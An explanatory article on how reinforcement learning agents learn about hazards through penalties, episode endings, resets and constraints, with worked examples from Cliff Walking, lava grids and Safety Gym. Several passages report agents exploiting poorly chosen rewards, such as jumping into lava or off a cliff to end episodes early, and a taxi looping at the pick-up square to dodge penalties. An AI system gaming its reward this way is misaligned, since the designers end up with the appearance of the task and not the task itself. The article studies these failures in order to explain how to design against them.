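# Penalties, Episode Endings and Resets as Hazard Signals for Learning Agents

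## How a learning agent is told that something is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment (a position on a board, the joint angles of a robot, the text of a conversation so far) and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

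Most designers want the agent to avoid certain states or actions, called hazards, such as a cliff edge, a collision, a fall or a harmful reply. The agent has to learn about hazards through the same channel from which it learns everything else, and designers usually signal them in one of three ways. They subtract points when the agent reaches the hazard (a penalty), end the attempt there (a termination), or put the agent back where it began (a reset). Each signal affects a different part of the learner's calculations and can go wrong in its own way. Designers also combine them, as in Cliff Walking, a standard textbook exercise that uses both a penalty and a reset.

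### Returns, values and the one-step update

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later, and at γ = 0.99, about nine tenths as much. Many tasks break into separate attempts, or episodes, each with its own return. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a chatbot conversation as an example of an episode whose length nobody knows in advance. It also describes the usual way to represent an ending mathematically, which is to have the agent enter an absorbing state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever.

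Since the agent cannot see future rewards, most algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each state, the value function V. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the simplest version corrects the estimate like this:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state the agent has reached. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. The learner corrects one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. Nearly everything below depends on what goes into the second term, γV(s′).

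For example, an agent might walk through a corridor of three states, A, B and H, where H is the hazard. It gets 0 for the step from A to B and −10 for the step from B to H, and then the episode ends. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first walk, V(A) stays at 0 because its target is 0, while V(B) moves halfway to its target of −10, reaching −5. On the second walk, A's target is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so V(A) falls to −2.25, and V(B) falls to −7.5. After a third walk the values are −4.5 and −8.75, and with enough repetition they settle at −9 and −10. V(A) falls even though the step from A to B carries no penalty, because A leads to B.

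That agent had no choice of route. Suppose it can also turn aside safely at B, for a return of 0. Many algorithms keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and use the highest estimate available in the next state as the future part of the target. The estimate for walking on from B then still sinks towards −10, but the estimate for the best action at B stays at 0, so the estimate at A stays at 0 too. The penalty lowers the estimate for only one move, whereas under the earlier rule it lowered the estimates along the whole corridor.

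### What each signal puts into the target

Suppose the hazard lies on a shortcut. The learner currently estimates the value of continuing from the hazard as 6 and the value of the start state as 4. γ is 0.9, and the step gives no reward.

| Signal at the hazard | Reward part | Future part | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 × 6 | 5.4 |
| Penalty of 10 | −10 | 0.9 × 6 | −4.6 |
| Termination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
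| Reset | 0 | 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |

The penalty changes the first half of the target but not the second, which is the value the agent expects after the hazard. The designer therefore has to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh that value. A penalty of 2 would leave a target of 3.4, which may well be higher than the target for any other action.

Termination changes the other half by setting the future value to 0. This is equivalent to a penalty equal to the future value the agent gives up, here 5.4, so the penalty grows automatically as the agent gets better at the task. Termination takes nothing away from an untrained agent whose estimates are all 0, and where every step loses points, ending the episode is better for the agent than continuing.

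How strongly a reset deters an agent depends on how much worse the start is than the agent's current position, and a reset can even benefit the agent. Suppose the start is worth 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is three steps from the start. If its only safe option is to walk back, that walk is worth 0.9³ × 4, or about 2.9. Stepping into the hazard returns it to the start in one step, which is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6.

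Termination and reset can be the same physical event. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a chain of three states in which every step costs 1 and a move right from the last state returns the agent to the first. That move would be an ordinary transition, but White makes it a termination by setting its discount factor to 0, so the learning target leaves out the start state's value. With a discount of 0.9 on the other moves (White's own chain uses 1), the three states are worth about −2.7, −1.9 and −1 to an agent that always moves right. If the last move also had a discount of 0.9, the costs would continue forever and every state would be worth −10.

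A discount between 0 and its full value acts as a milder ending, and White calls a small but positive discount a soft termination. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a graded version to hazards by multiplying the discount factor at each step by exp(−λc), where c is the total size of the violations at that step and λ sets the severity. If λc is 0.5, future rewards keep about 61 percent of the weight they would otherwise have; if it is 3, they keep about 5 percent. A hazard can therefore count as a full or partial termination in the learner's calculations while the simulation continues.

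### When the clock runs out

Episodes also stop for reasons unrelated to danger. Researchers have limited time and want the agent to practise from many starting points, so they cut each episode off after, say, 1,000 steps, which is called truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used library of training environments, defines termination by the state the agent has reached and truncation by the time that has passed. The value of what follows a termination is 0, but after a truncation the learner should still use its estimate for the last state, because the agent could have gone on collecting rewards.

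A learner that treats a time limit as a termination can mistake a safe state for a dangerous one. At γ = 0.99, a walking robot that earns 1 point per step and has learned never to fall has a future worth 100. If the time limit stops it in mid-stride, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is 100. A learner that treats the timeout as a termination uses a target of 1, the same as if the robot had fallen on that step. This lowers the estimated value of a good posture, and the estimate rises again the next time the robot passes through that posture without a timeout. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that these conflicting updates leave the estimate at a rough average of the two targets. They also noticed that on some walking tasks the standard learner did well at first and then levelled off. Their explanation is that an agent reaches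 the time limit more often as it improves, and so receives more false signals of failure.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly in a gridworld, a small board of squares, with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and each episode lasts at most three steps. A learner that treated timeouts as real endings always headed for the nearer goal. When the same learner kept its estimate of future reward at the timeout, it headed for the goal worth 50. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Pardo and colleagues used episodes of only 200 steps to train an agent that could hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant improvements from the same correction, most of all on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies whose episodes more readily reach the time limit.

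For years the standard software made this mistake easy. OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single flag, "done", for both kinds of ending and kept the reason in a side field. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports in its post *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that most users treated the two as identical. In July 2022 the Foundation checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Version 0.26 replaced the single flag with two. The maintainers rejected subtler fixes because old code would have kept running with the error.

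The opposite error, treating a termination as a truncation, matters just as much for hazards. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, which is right if the boundary is only the edge of the laboratory floor. If the designer wants the robot to stay inside the boundary, truncation gives the learner no warning, because it still uses its value estimate for the state beyond the boundary, as though the episode had continued.

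Some time limits are part of the task. Reaching one is then a true termination, and nothing that would happen afterwards can hurt the agent. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race in which the car is bound to crash just past the finishing line, but the driver receives no penalty for it. Pardo and colleagues show the same effect in a game with two states. Jumping from the first state to the second earns 1 point, but the agent then loses 1 point per step and cannot leave. An agent that can see the clock learns to wait and jump on the last move. On Hopper, an agent that could see the clock threw itself forward just before time ran out.

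### Resets the learner never sees

After nearly every episode, however it ended, the software returns the agent to a starting state so that the next episode can begin. In most training code, the learner receives no transition from the last state to the starting state, and it does not use the starting state's value to update the last state's value. Pardo and colleagues state that the agent does not experience this move in their method.

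"The agent goes back to the start when it hits the hazard" is an incomplete description of a training set-up, because it fits three cases that look the same on screen but give the learner different targets. If the learner receives the move back to the start as an ordinary step, the target contains γ times the value of the start. If the code records a termination and then resets, the target contains 0 instead. If the code records a truncation and then resets, the target contains the value of the hazard state, as if the agent could have continued from there.

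### Two questions for every case

A hazard signal must first of all make avoiding the hazard the policy with the highest return. Otherwise, an agent that maximises its return can learn to dash through the hazard, end the episode early on purpose, or fall into an inaction trap, where it does nothing because acting risks penalties. White's paper gives an example with a simulated taxi that receives a penalty for every step. In one version, the discount dropped to 0 whenever the taxi was in the pick-up square with a passenger aboard. The taxi collected its passenger, then kept driving out one square and back in without ever delivering anyone, because each re-entry excluded the penalties for the journey ahead from its return.

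Even a sensible penalty works only on average, because an ordinary learner maximizes expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger with two policies whose expected returns are 311 and 310, leaving out a term they share. The worst outcome is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second. An ordinary learner prefers the first because its expected return is one point higher. For this reason, some designers take the hazard out of the reward and count it as a separate cost with a limit, called a constraint.

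A penalty also affects the estimated values of other states. Updates carry it backwards along the agent's path, and the discount factor controls how quickly it weakens. Ten steps before B in the corridor, the −10 has shrunk to about −3.5 at γ = 0.9, but only to about −9 at γ = 0.99. If the agent uses a neural network instead of a table with one entry per state, all its values depend on shared parameters, so lowering the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for states that look similar. This can be useful, since no agent can visit every dangerous state, but it can also cause over-generalisation, in which the agent avoids harmless states that resemble dangerous ones. Later training can also undo what the agent learned about a danger by changing the same shared parameters.

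All of this works only once the agent has met the hazard. In the corridor, V(B) fell only after the agent had stepped from B into H, and V(A) fell only after it had come back and walked towards B again. García and Fernández note that most algorithms start with no knowledge of the task and explore at least partly at random, which can lead the agent into states that damage it or things around it. Reaching such a state in a simulator wastes computing time, but it can destroy a real helicopter.

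All the ways to soften the requirement bring in experience from elsewhere. The designer can start the learner with prior knowledge, derive a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, or let a teacher give advice during training. García and Fernández describe how the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started with a pool of candidate controllers that included neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. A learner can also apply what it knows about a similar hazard, if its estimates generalise in the right direction.

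An agent that has learned to avoid B still has to visit B to learn more about it. Because it stops visiting, its estimate of B's value stays where the last bad experience left it, even if that estimate is too low or the hazard has since moved.

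## Cliff Walking: a penalty of 100 and a return to the start

Cliff Walking is an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The board has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner by moving up, down, left or right. The ten squares between those corners are the cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a move onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The widely used software version, Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, keeps these rules and ends the episode only at the goal. A fall therefore brings a penalty and a reset within one episode, and the learner receives the move back to the start as an ordinary step. The textbook does not discount rewards (γ = 1), so the return is their sum.

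The shortest safe route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven to the right along the edge of the cliff, and one down. A route one row higher takes 15 moves and the top row takes 17, so an agent that never makes a wrong move should walk along the edge.

Agents make mistakes in training because they have to try moves that look bad to find out whether they are. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε, the agent picks a move at random, and otherwise it takes the "greedy" move, the one with the highest estimated value. Sutton and Barto set ε to 0.1. Since the random pick can also be the greedy move, the agent takes the greedy move 92.5 percent of the time and each of the other three 2.5 percent of the time. At the edge of the cliff, one of those three moves takes the agent over it.

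### Q-learning and SARSA

Both algorithms in the textbook's comparison keep a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each move in each square. After a move a from square s to square s′ with reward r, Q-learning makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all the moves a′ available in the next square, so Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best move next, whatever it really does. SARSA first picks the next move, random choices included, and then uses the estimate for that move:

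Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA is named for what goes into one update: state, action, reward, state, action. Rummery and Niranjan introduced the method in 1994, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). SARSA is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one.

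A single step along the edge shows the difference. Squares D and E are next to each other, directly above the cliff, and E is seven moves from the goal. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for faultless play from E onwards. Moving right from E is then worth −7, moving up or left is worth −9, and stepping down is worth −113 (100 for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start). The agent now moves right from D to E.

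Q-learning's target is −8, which is −1 plus the best value at E. It doesn't change even if the agent's next move is a random step off the cliff, because that fall counts only towards the estimate for stepping down from E, which is already −113.

SARSA's target depends on what the agent does at E. It is −8 if the agent goes right, −10 if it goes up or left, and −114 if it steps down. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is −10.75. The chance of a slip at E therefore lowers the value of the move from D by nearly 3 points, and the same thing can happen at ten squares along the edge. Together, these risks lower the expected return by well over 20 points, while a route one row higher takes 2 extra moves. SARSA therefore learns to move away from the edge.

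### What the textbook's agents scored

Sutton and Barto plotted the sum of rewards in each of 500 training episodes. After both learners settled, SARSA scored roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50. Q-learning had found the values of the best possible policy but scored worse because its agent kept falling off the cliff. SARSA took a longer path through the upper part of the board.

The route along the edge has eleven squares where one wrong move takes the agent over the cliff, including the start, where the wrong move is to the right. With a 2.5 percent chance of making that move at each square, the agent falls on about one crossing in four (1 − 0.975¹¹ is 0.24). Since it has to begin again after every fall, it averages about 0.32 falls per episode, or about 32 points in penalties, which accounts for most of the gap between the two curves.

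The famous graph is weak evidence by itself. According to a caption in a draft edition, reproduced in McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026), it shows a single run, smoothed by averaging over 10 successive episodes. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) ran a far larger test in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*. Expected Sarsa replaces the estimate for the next move with the average over all possible next moves, weighted by their probabilities, so its target in the example above would always be −10.75. They averaged 50,000 runs for the first 100 episodes and 10 runs for 100,000 episodes. Expected Sarsa scored better than Q-learning at every learning rate they tried.

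They also noticed that Q-learning first takes a detour well back from the cliff, then shortens it until the path runs along the edge. As its estimates improve, its agent falls more often. At high learning rates, SARSA's estimates diverged in the long run, and its average over 100,000 episodes was worse than its average over the first 100. An agent can evidently learn to keep away from a cliff and then get worse at it, even on an unchanging board of 48 squares.

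### Whose mistakes does the learner count?

SARSA and Q-learning received the same penalty for falling, but only SARSA kept its distance from the cliff, because its estimates include the effects of its own random moves and Q-learning's do not. A designer therefore cannot tell from the penalty alone how cautious an agent will be.

The type of hazard signal makes little difference here. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a board on which a fall brings a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, and reaching the goal brings a reward of 50. With ε at 0.3, Q-learning again walks directly above the cliff and SARSA keeps a safe distance. Jensen also compares Q-learners with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. More exploration lowers the score because the agent falls more often and has only one goal to discover.

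According to the textbook, if ε, the probability of a random move, gradually shrinks to zero, both algorithms end up with the optimal policy, which follows the edge. By a rough count, the switch on this board happens at about ε = 0.0075. Below that, falls along the edge reduce the return by less on average than the 2 extra moves of the higher route. So a designer who trains with SARSA and slowly reduces exploration, as is common, will lose the safety margin.

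Which path is better depends on what happens after training. If the agent stops exploring and its moves always work, Q-learning's path is better, because SARSA's detour protects against mistakes the agent no longer makes. But a robot that learned to travel along the edge on a dry floor has no room for error if its wheels skid on a wet one.

Q-learning does not account for accidents that come from its own exploration, but it can account for those caused by the environment if they happen during training. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the board, the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. A move to the right along the edge can therefore end in the cliff, and the −100 goes into the estimate for moving right. In the ordinary version, the same fall follows a random choice to step down, so the −100 goes into the estimate for stepping down. Q-learning can ignore that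 estimate by never choosing to step down, but it cannot ignore the estimate for moving right, because following the edge requires that move.

An off-policy learner can be cautious during training in other ways. The 2015 paper *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* tests G-learning, an algorithm that penalises deterministic policies early in training so that its estimates at that stage allow for random moves. With ε at 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa and converged on the correct values faster than either Expected Sarsa or Q-learning.

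### Four versions of the cliff

Exploration explains why two learners treat the same cliff differently. Removing exploration and changing the rules helps show what the penalty and the reset each contribute. Suppose the agent makes no random moves and rewards are still undiscounted. From the start, it can walk to the goal in 13 moves for a return of −13, or it can step right into the cliff. In the versions with a reset, the fall sends it back to the start, and it then walks to the goal.

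| Rule at the cliff | Return without a fall | Return with one fall | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 and a reset | −13 | −113 | Avoid the cliff |
| −1 and a reset | −13 | −14 | Avoid the cliff, by 1 point |
| −1 and termination | −13 | −1 | Step off at once |
| −P and termination | −13 | −P | Avoid the cliff only if P is more than 13 |

The original rules leave no doubt. Falling costs 100 points more than not falling, and almost all of that comes from the penalty.

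If a fall carries only the ordinary 1-point penalty, the reset is the main deterrent, and its effect grows as the agent makes progress. At the start, a fall wastes only one move. On the last square above the cliff, two moves from the goal, it turns a return of −2 into −14, a loss of 12. Averaged over the whole edge, the effect is still too small to make a learner take a safer route. With ε at 0.1, random falls along the edge would lower the return by about 1.9 points per crossing, and the higher route would lower it by 2, so even SARSA would not benefit from leaving the edge. In the textbook, SARSA takes the safer route because of the 100-point penalty.

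Discounting weakens the reset further, because the wasted move adds a step to the end of the episode, where rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, the loss from the reset after a fall at the start shrinks from 1 point to about a quarter of a point.

If stepping off the cliff ends the episode with only the ordinary reward of −1, an agent that maximises its return will step off at once, because every further move loses another point. This behaviour results from the designer's choice of rewards, not from a fault in the learning algorithm.

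A penalty for falling makes jumping off the cliff the worse choice only if it exceeds the points the agent would lose by walking to the goal. On this board, that means more than 13 points. The start requires the largest penalty, because the cliff is one move away and the goal is 13. A longer board needs a larger penalty. With 100 columns, the safe walk takes 101 moves, so the agent would do better to jump even with a penalty of 100. The same problem arises in a more general form in lava worlds and the Safety Gym benchmark.

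The 13-point figure also applies only to an agent that knows the shortest route, so a penalty that is large enough for a trained agent may be too small early in training. An untrained agent may wander for 150 moves, losing 150 points, before it finds the goal. A fall that loses 100 points and ends the episode is then the better outcome, and a learner that evaluates its current policy, as SARSA does, can come to prefer it.

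A reward at the goal can make falling the worse choice even without a penalty. On Jensen's board, which is 10 columns wide, the shortest route takes 11 moves and returns 40 points, because the first ten moves lose 1 point each and the last earns 50. A fall with no penalty would return −1 and forfeit the 40. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses similar rules, giving 100 points for the goal and −100 for the cliff and ending the episode at either. *QnRL* (2026), a paper on quantum reinforcement learning, keeps the textbook's reset and adds a time limit. All three papers describe the task as cliff walking or a cliff world, but their results are hard to compare because the cliff deters the agent for different reasons in each.

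### What a small board leaves out

The agent cannot recognise a cliff. Gymnasium gives it only the number of its square, and a table stores a separate estimate for each move from each square. Eleven moves lead into the cliff, and the agent learns nothing about the other ten by falling from one of them. Every move has a negative reward, so if all estimates start at 0, a move's estimate drops below 0 once the agent tries it, and untried moves look better than tried ones. Even an agent that never explores at random will eventually step into the cliff once from each edge square it keeps visiting, because that will be the only move there still estimated at 0.

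Jensen explains that for larger problems, researchers replace the table with a function such as a neural network, assuming that similar states have similar values. One fall can then lower the estimated values of squares the agent has never visited, but sharing parameters between states also risks over-generalisation and forgetting.

Falls on this board also do no damage. Each one only subtracts 100 points from the total reward and sends the agent back to the start. At 0.32 falls per episode, Q-learning would fall around 160 times in 500 episodes. In the textbook, those falls amount to a moderately bad score, but a real robot's first fall would end the experiment.

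The return alone doesn't show how often an agent falls. An average return of −50 could come from an agent that wanders for 50 moves and never falls, or from one that usually walks straight to the goal but falls in one episode out of four. The difference matters to someone who has to pay for the robot, and only a separate count of the falls reveals it.

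## Lava and Safety Gym: how large a penalty must be

On the Cliff Walking board, a designer can count squares to work out that the penalty for a fall that ends the episode must be more than 13 points. The designer of a walking robot can't calculate the penalty this way, and usually guesses one, trains the agent, looks at the result and guesses again. Some researchers have tried to replace the guess with a formula. Others think the designer should leave the hazard out of the reward and instead limit how often the agent may reach it.

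Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty for failure always makes the best policy a safe one, and that a larger penalty does not harm the best policy. They also warn that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. The formulas below therefore give a penalty that is large enough but may be far larger than the task needs.

### A bound from the range of rewards

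Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) begin *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* with a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too close and too fast, braking will not prevent a collision, even though none has happened yet. They call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a hazard but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. The designer has to list the hazards but does not have to know which states are irrecoverable. The proof assumes only that a hazard follows an irrecoverable state within H steps, which for the car is roughly the time it needs to stop.

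The hazard is an absorbing state that gives a reward of −C at every step, forever. With discounting, that adds up to a single sum of −C/(1 − γ). An unsafe action turns out best if the agent collects the highest possible reward, r_max, on each of the H steps before the hazard:

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action turns out worst if the agent gets the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step from then on:

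r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is sufficient if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, it works out as follows.

| Discount factor | Steps to the hazard (H) | Penalty per step | As a single sum | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 100 |
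| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | about 15,100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 10 |

The required penalty grows so quickly because the agent discounts future penalties. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for only 37 percent of its full weight, while rewards along the way are discounted less. An agent with a lower γ discounts more heavily, so it needs a larger penalty relative to the rewards it can collect.

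Adding the same bonus to every reward lowers the required C by the amount of the bonus. If rewards run from 0.1 to 1 and H is 10, the bound drops just below 0, so ending the episode without a penalty is enough. Many simulated walking tasks include such a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks because it would have built the safety goal into the task reward.

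If the agent loses 1 point per step, the bound requires C to be more than 1, which is equivalent to a single penalty of more than 100 at γ = 0.99. A penalty of only 13 was enough in the cliff task because the agent stops losing points when it reaches the goal, whereas the bound must also hold for an agent that never stops losing them.

### A second proof, and what randomness does to both

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar formula for a different problem, deciding when a vehicle should switch from an experimental controller to a trusted backup. It proves that a penalty of r_max/(γ^n(1 − γ)) is sufficient if rewards are never negative and the system has n possible states. For a top reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this penalty is about 110.6 for n = 10 and 273 for n = 100.

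Both figures are exactly 100 more than the single sums from the first bound, and 100 is the largest possible return. In Miller and colleagues' proof, the system can keep collecting rewards after the hazard, so the penalty has to outweigh those rewards too. An absorbing hazard prevents the system from collecting them, so the penalty only has to cover the rest.

For training, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of an episode, 150 or 400 steps. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the penalties come to about 420 and 1,490. The resulting controllers avoided every collision in the test scenarios, including some with starting conditions not used in training. The right penalty wasn't sufficient by itself, though. In one scenario the learner found a safe policy only with neural network layers twice as wide, and the researchers chose the final controllers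 from those already shown to be safe.

Both proofs assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. When results are random, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the smallest probability of any path of length n. If the rarest event at each step has a probability of 0.1 and n is 10, the penalty could become ten billion times larger.

Thomas and colleagues outline a different extension, in which the agent should take only actions whose risk of ever reaching a hazard is below a threshold p. Their formula divides by qγ^H − p, where q is the minimum probability that a too-risky action leads to a hazard within H steps, so it works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also note that q cannot be greater than p, so no penalty satisfies their condition if the top reward is positive.

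A penalty cannot by itself enforce a limit on risk, however carefully its size is calculated, because it lowers an action's value in proportion to its risk. If the threshold is 20 percent and two actions carry risks of 19.9 and 20.1 percent, a penalty P separates their values by only 0.002 × P, so the agent takes the riskier action whenever its reward is higher by more than that. A larger P would stop it, but would also make the agent give up reward to cut its risk from 19.9 to 19.7 percent, even though both are under the threshold.

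### Imagined accidents

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm called SMBPO. It learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and trains on both the simulated steps and real ones. The agent can therefore encounter many of its hazards in the simulated steps. After every episode, the algorithm recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

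They tested SMBPO on four simulated bodies, where a violation meant falling over or, for the running "cheetah", touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, SMBPO matched or beat four safety methods that learn no model, with far fewer violations. Because SMBPO had both a penalty and a learned model, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A better control is the same algorithm with C set to 0, which learned about as quickly but had more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand at several values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning.

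Massiani and colleagues' result that a larger penalty does no harm applies to the best policy, not to how long an agent takes to find it. In a table of value estimates with a learning rate of 0.1, a single accident with a penalty of 1,000 lowers an estimate by about 100 points. If the accident was a rare slip, it takes 44 ordinary updates to bring the estimate back to within 1 point of its earlier value, and meanwhile the agent avoids a move that may be good.

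### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) relates the required penalty to how much influence the agent has over the outcome. Its Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe, whatever rewards the task gives. "Safe" here means that the policy has the lowest achievable probability of ending in a hazard, which may be more than 0.

The size of the penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest time, on average, that the agent can take to reach the end of an episode. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. An earlier version of the paper gave an exact formula:

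penalty = (R_max − R_min) × diameter / controllability

The paper introduces the idea with a short chain of states, and four states are enough to check the formula by hand: a start, a waypoint, a goal and a hazard. From the start, the agent can jump, which lands it on the goal or the hazard with equal probability, or walk to the goal through the waypoint, which takes two steps and never fails. The diameter is 2, and walking instead of jumping raises the probability of ending safely by 0.5. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, the formula gives a penalty of 1 × 2/0.5 = 4.

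The least favourable task gives a reward of −1 for each step of the walk and 0 for a successful jump. Walking returns −2, and jumping returns minus half the penalty. The agent therefore prefers to walk only if the penalty is more than 4, which matches the formula exactly.

Other tasks on the same chain need a smaller penalty. If the agent loses 1 point for every move, including a successful jump, a penalty above 3 is enough. If it loses nothing for walking and 1 point for a successful jump, the safe route also gives the highest reward, so no penalty is needed. The earlier version included a theorem that any penalty below the formula's value makes the best policy unsafe for every task. The chain is a counterexample, because the agent walks when the penalty is 3.5 and each move loses 1 point. The correct claim is that any penalty below the formula's value fails for at least one task.

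The definition of controllability also has to leave out ties. If the chain had a second walk that was just as safe, the smallest difference between policies would be 0 and the penalty would be infinite. The formula also makes sense only for policies that do not choose at random, because a policy that jumps once in a thousand attempts differs from one that always walks by only 0.0005, which would raise the calculated penalty from 4 to 4,000.

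By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had replaced the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. They also proved that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This fits with Massiani and colleagues' warning about the smallest sufficient penalty.

In practice, the agent estimates a penalty from what it has learned so far. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest form of the rule. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, and uses the difference between them as the penalty for reaching a hazard. If those values are −20 and 30, the penalty is 50. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

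The penalty starts small, while all the value estimates are near 0, and grows as the agent learns how much the task is worth. An untrained agent therefore loses little when it hits a hazard, which may help it explore but doesn't protect the robot. Each penalty could also make the next one larger, because it lowers the values of the states next to the hazard, and one of those may become the new lowest value.

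### Results on lava and in Safety Gym

The lava grid is a small board on which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. With very small penalties, agents ended their episodes early by stepping into the lava. Very large penalties kept them out but lengthened training, and the learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. The researchers then tested three rates at which the agent's moves slipped, from never to half the time. Without slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough to minimize failures. With more slipping, the agent learned a larger penalty and took the longer, safer route. Its failure rate still rose because it started right beside the lava, and no policy could remove the risk of slipping in.

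Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of simulated robot tasks that report the reward and a separate cost for entering a hazard. Researchers usually measure the total cost over an episode of 1,000 steps, and often set a limit of 25. Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that an agent can stay within a limit of this size without minimising its chance of reaching a hazard. They made one of the tasks harder by ending the episode at the first hazard. If each hazard adds 1 to the cost, the total in that version can never exceed 1, so a limit of 25 would have no effect. In their main comparison, they set the limit to 0.

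All the agents learned with versions of TRPO, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. One ignored the cost, two treated it as a constraint, and one used the learned penalty. The first three earned high returns but kept failing often. Their episodes were short, which suggests they rushed towards the goal to collect reward before they crashed. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still reached the goal, though with a lower return, because the task also rewards every bit of progress towards it.

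The result partly reversed on the original task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. With the constrained agents' limit set to 25, the penalised agent still had fewer accidents during training, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. This reversal is not very surprising, since the theory covers only hazards that end the episode, but it means that the good result depends on combining the penalty with termination.

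The method also treats all hazards as equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that a broken vase and an injured child should not carry the same penalty. They suggest weighting hazards in future work, which would require someone to choose the weights.

### Safety as a limit

The standard framework for limiting hazards, instead of penalizing them in the reward, is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a learning task by its states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds a cost function c and a limit d. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) define the agent's goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected return J_r(π) among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most d. If c is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, and every hazard ends the episode, J_c is the failure rate, and d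 = 0.02 means that at most 2 percent of episodes may end in a hazard.

For small problems with known rules, a computer can sometimes solve this directly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for the result that linear programming solves such problems under certain assumptions. The larger problems usually call for a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that turns the limit into part of the objective:

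minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π: J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The learner alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below. While the multiplier λ is fixed, the term λd is constant and doesn't affect the choice of policy, so the learner maximizes an ordinary reward, r − λc, with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost.

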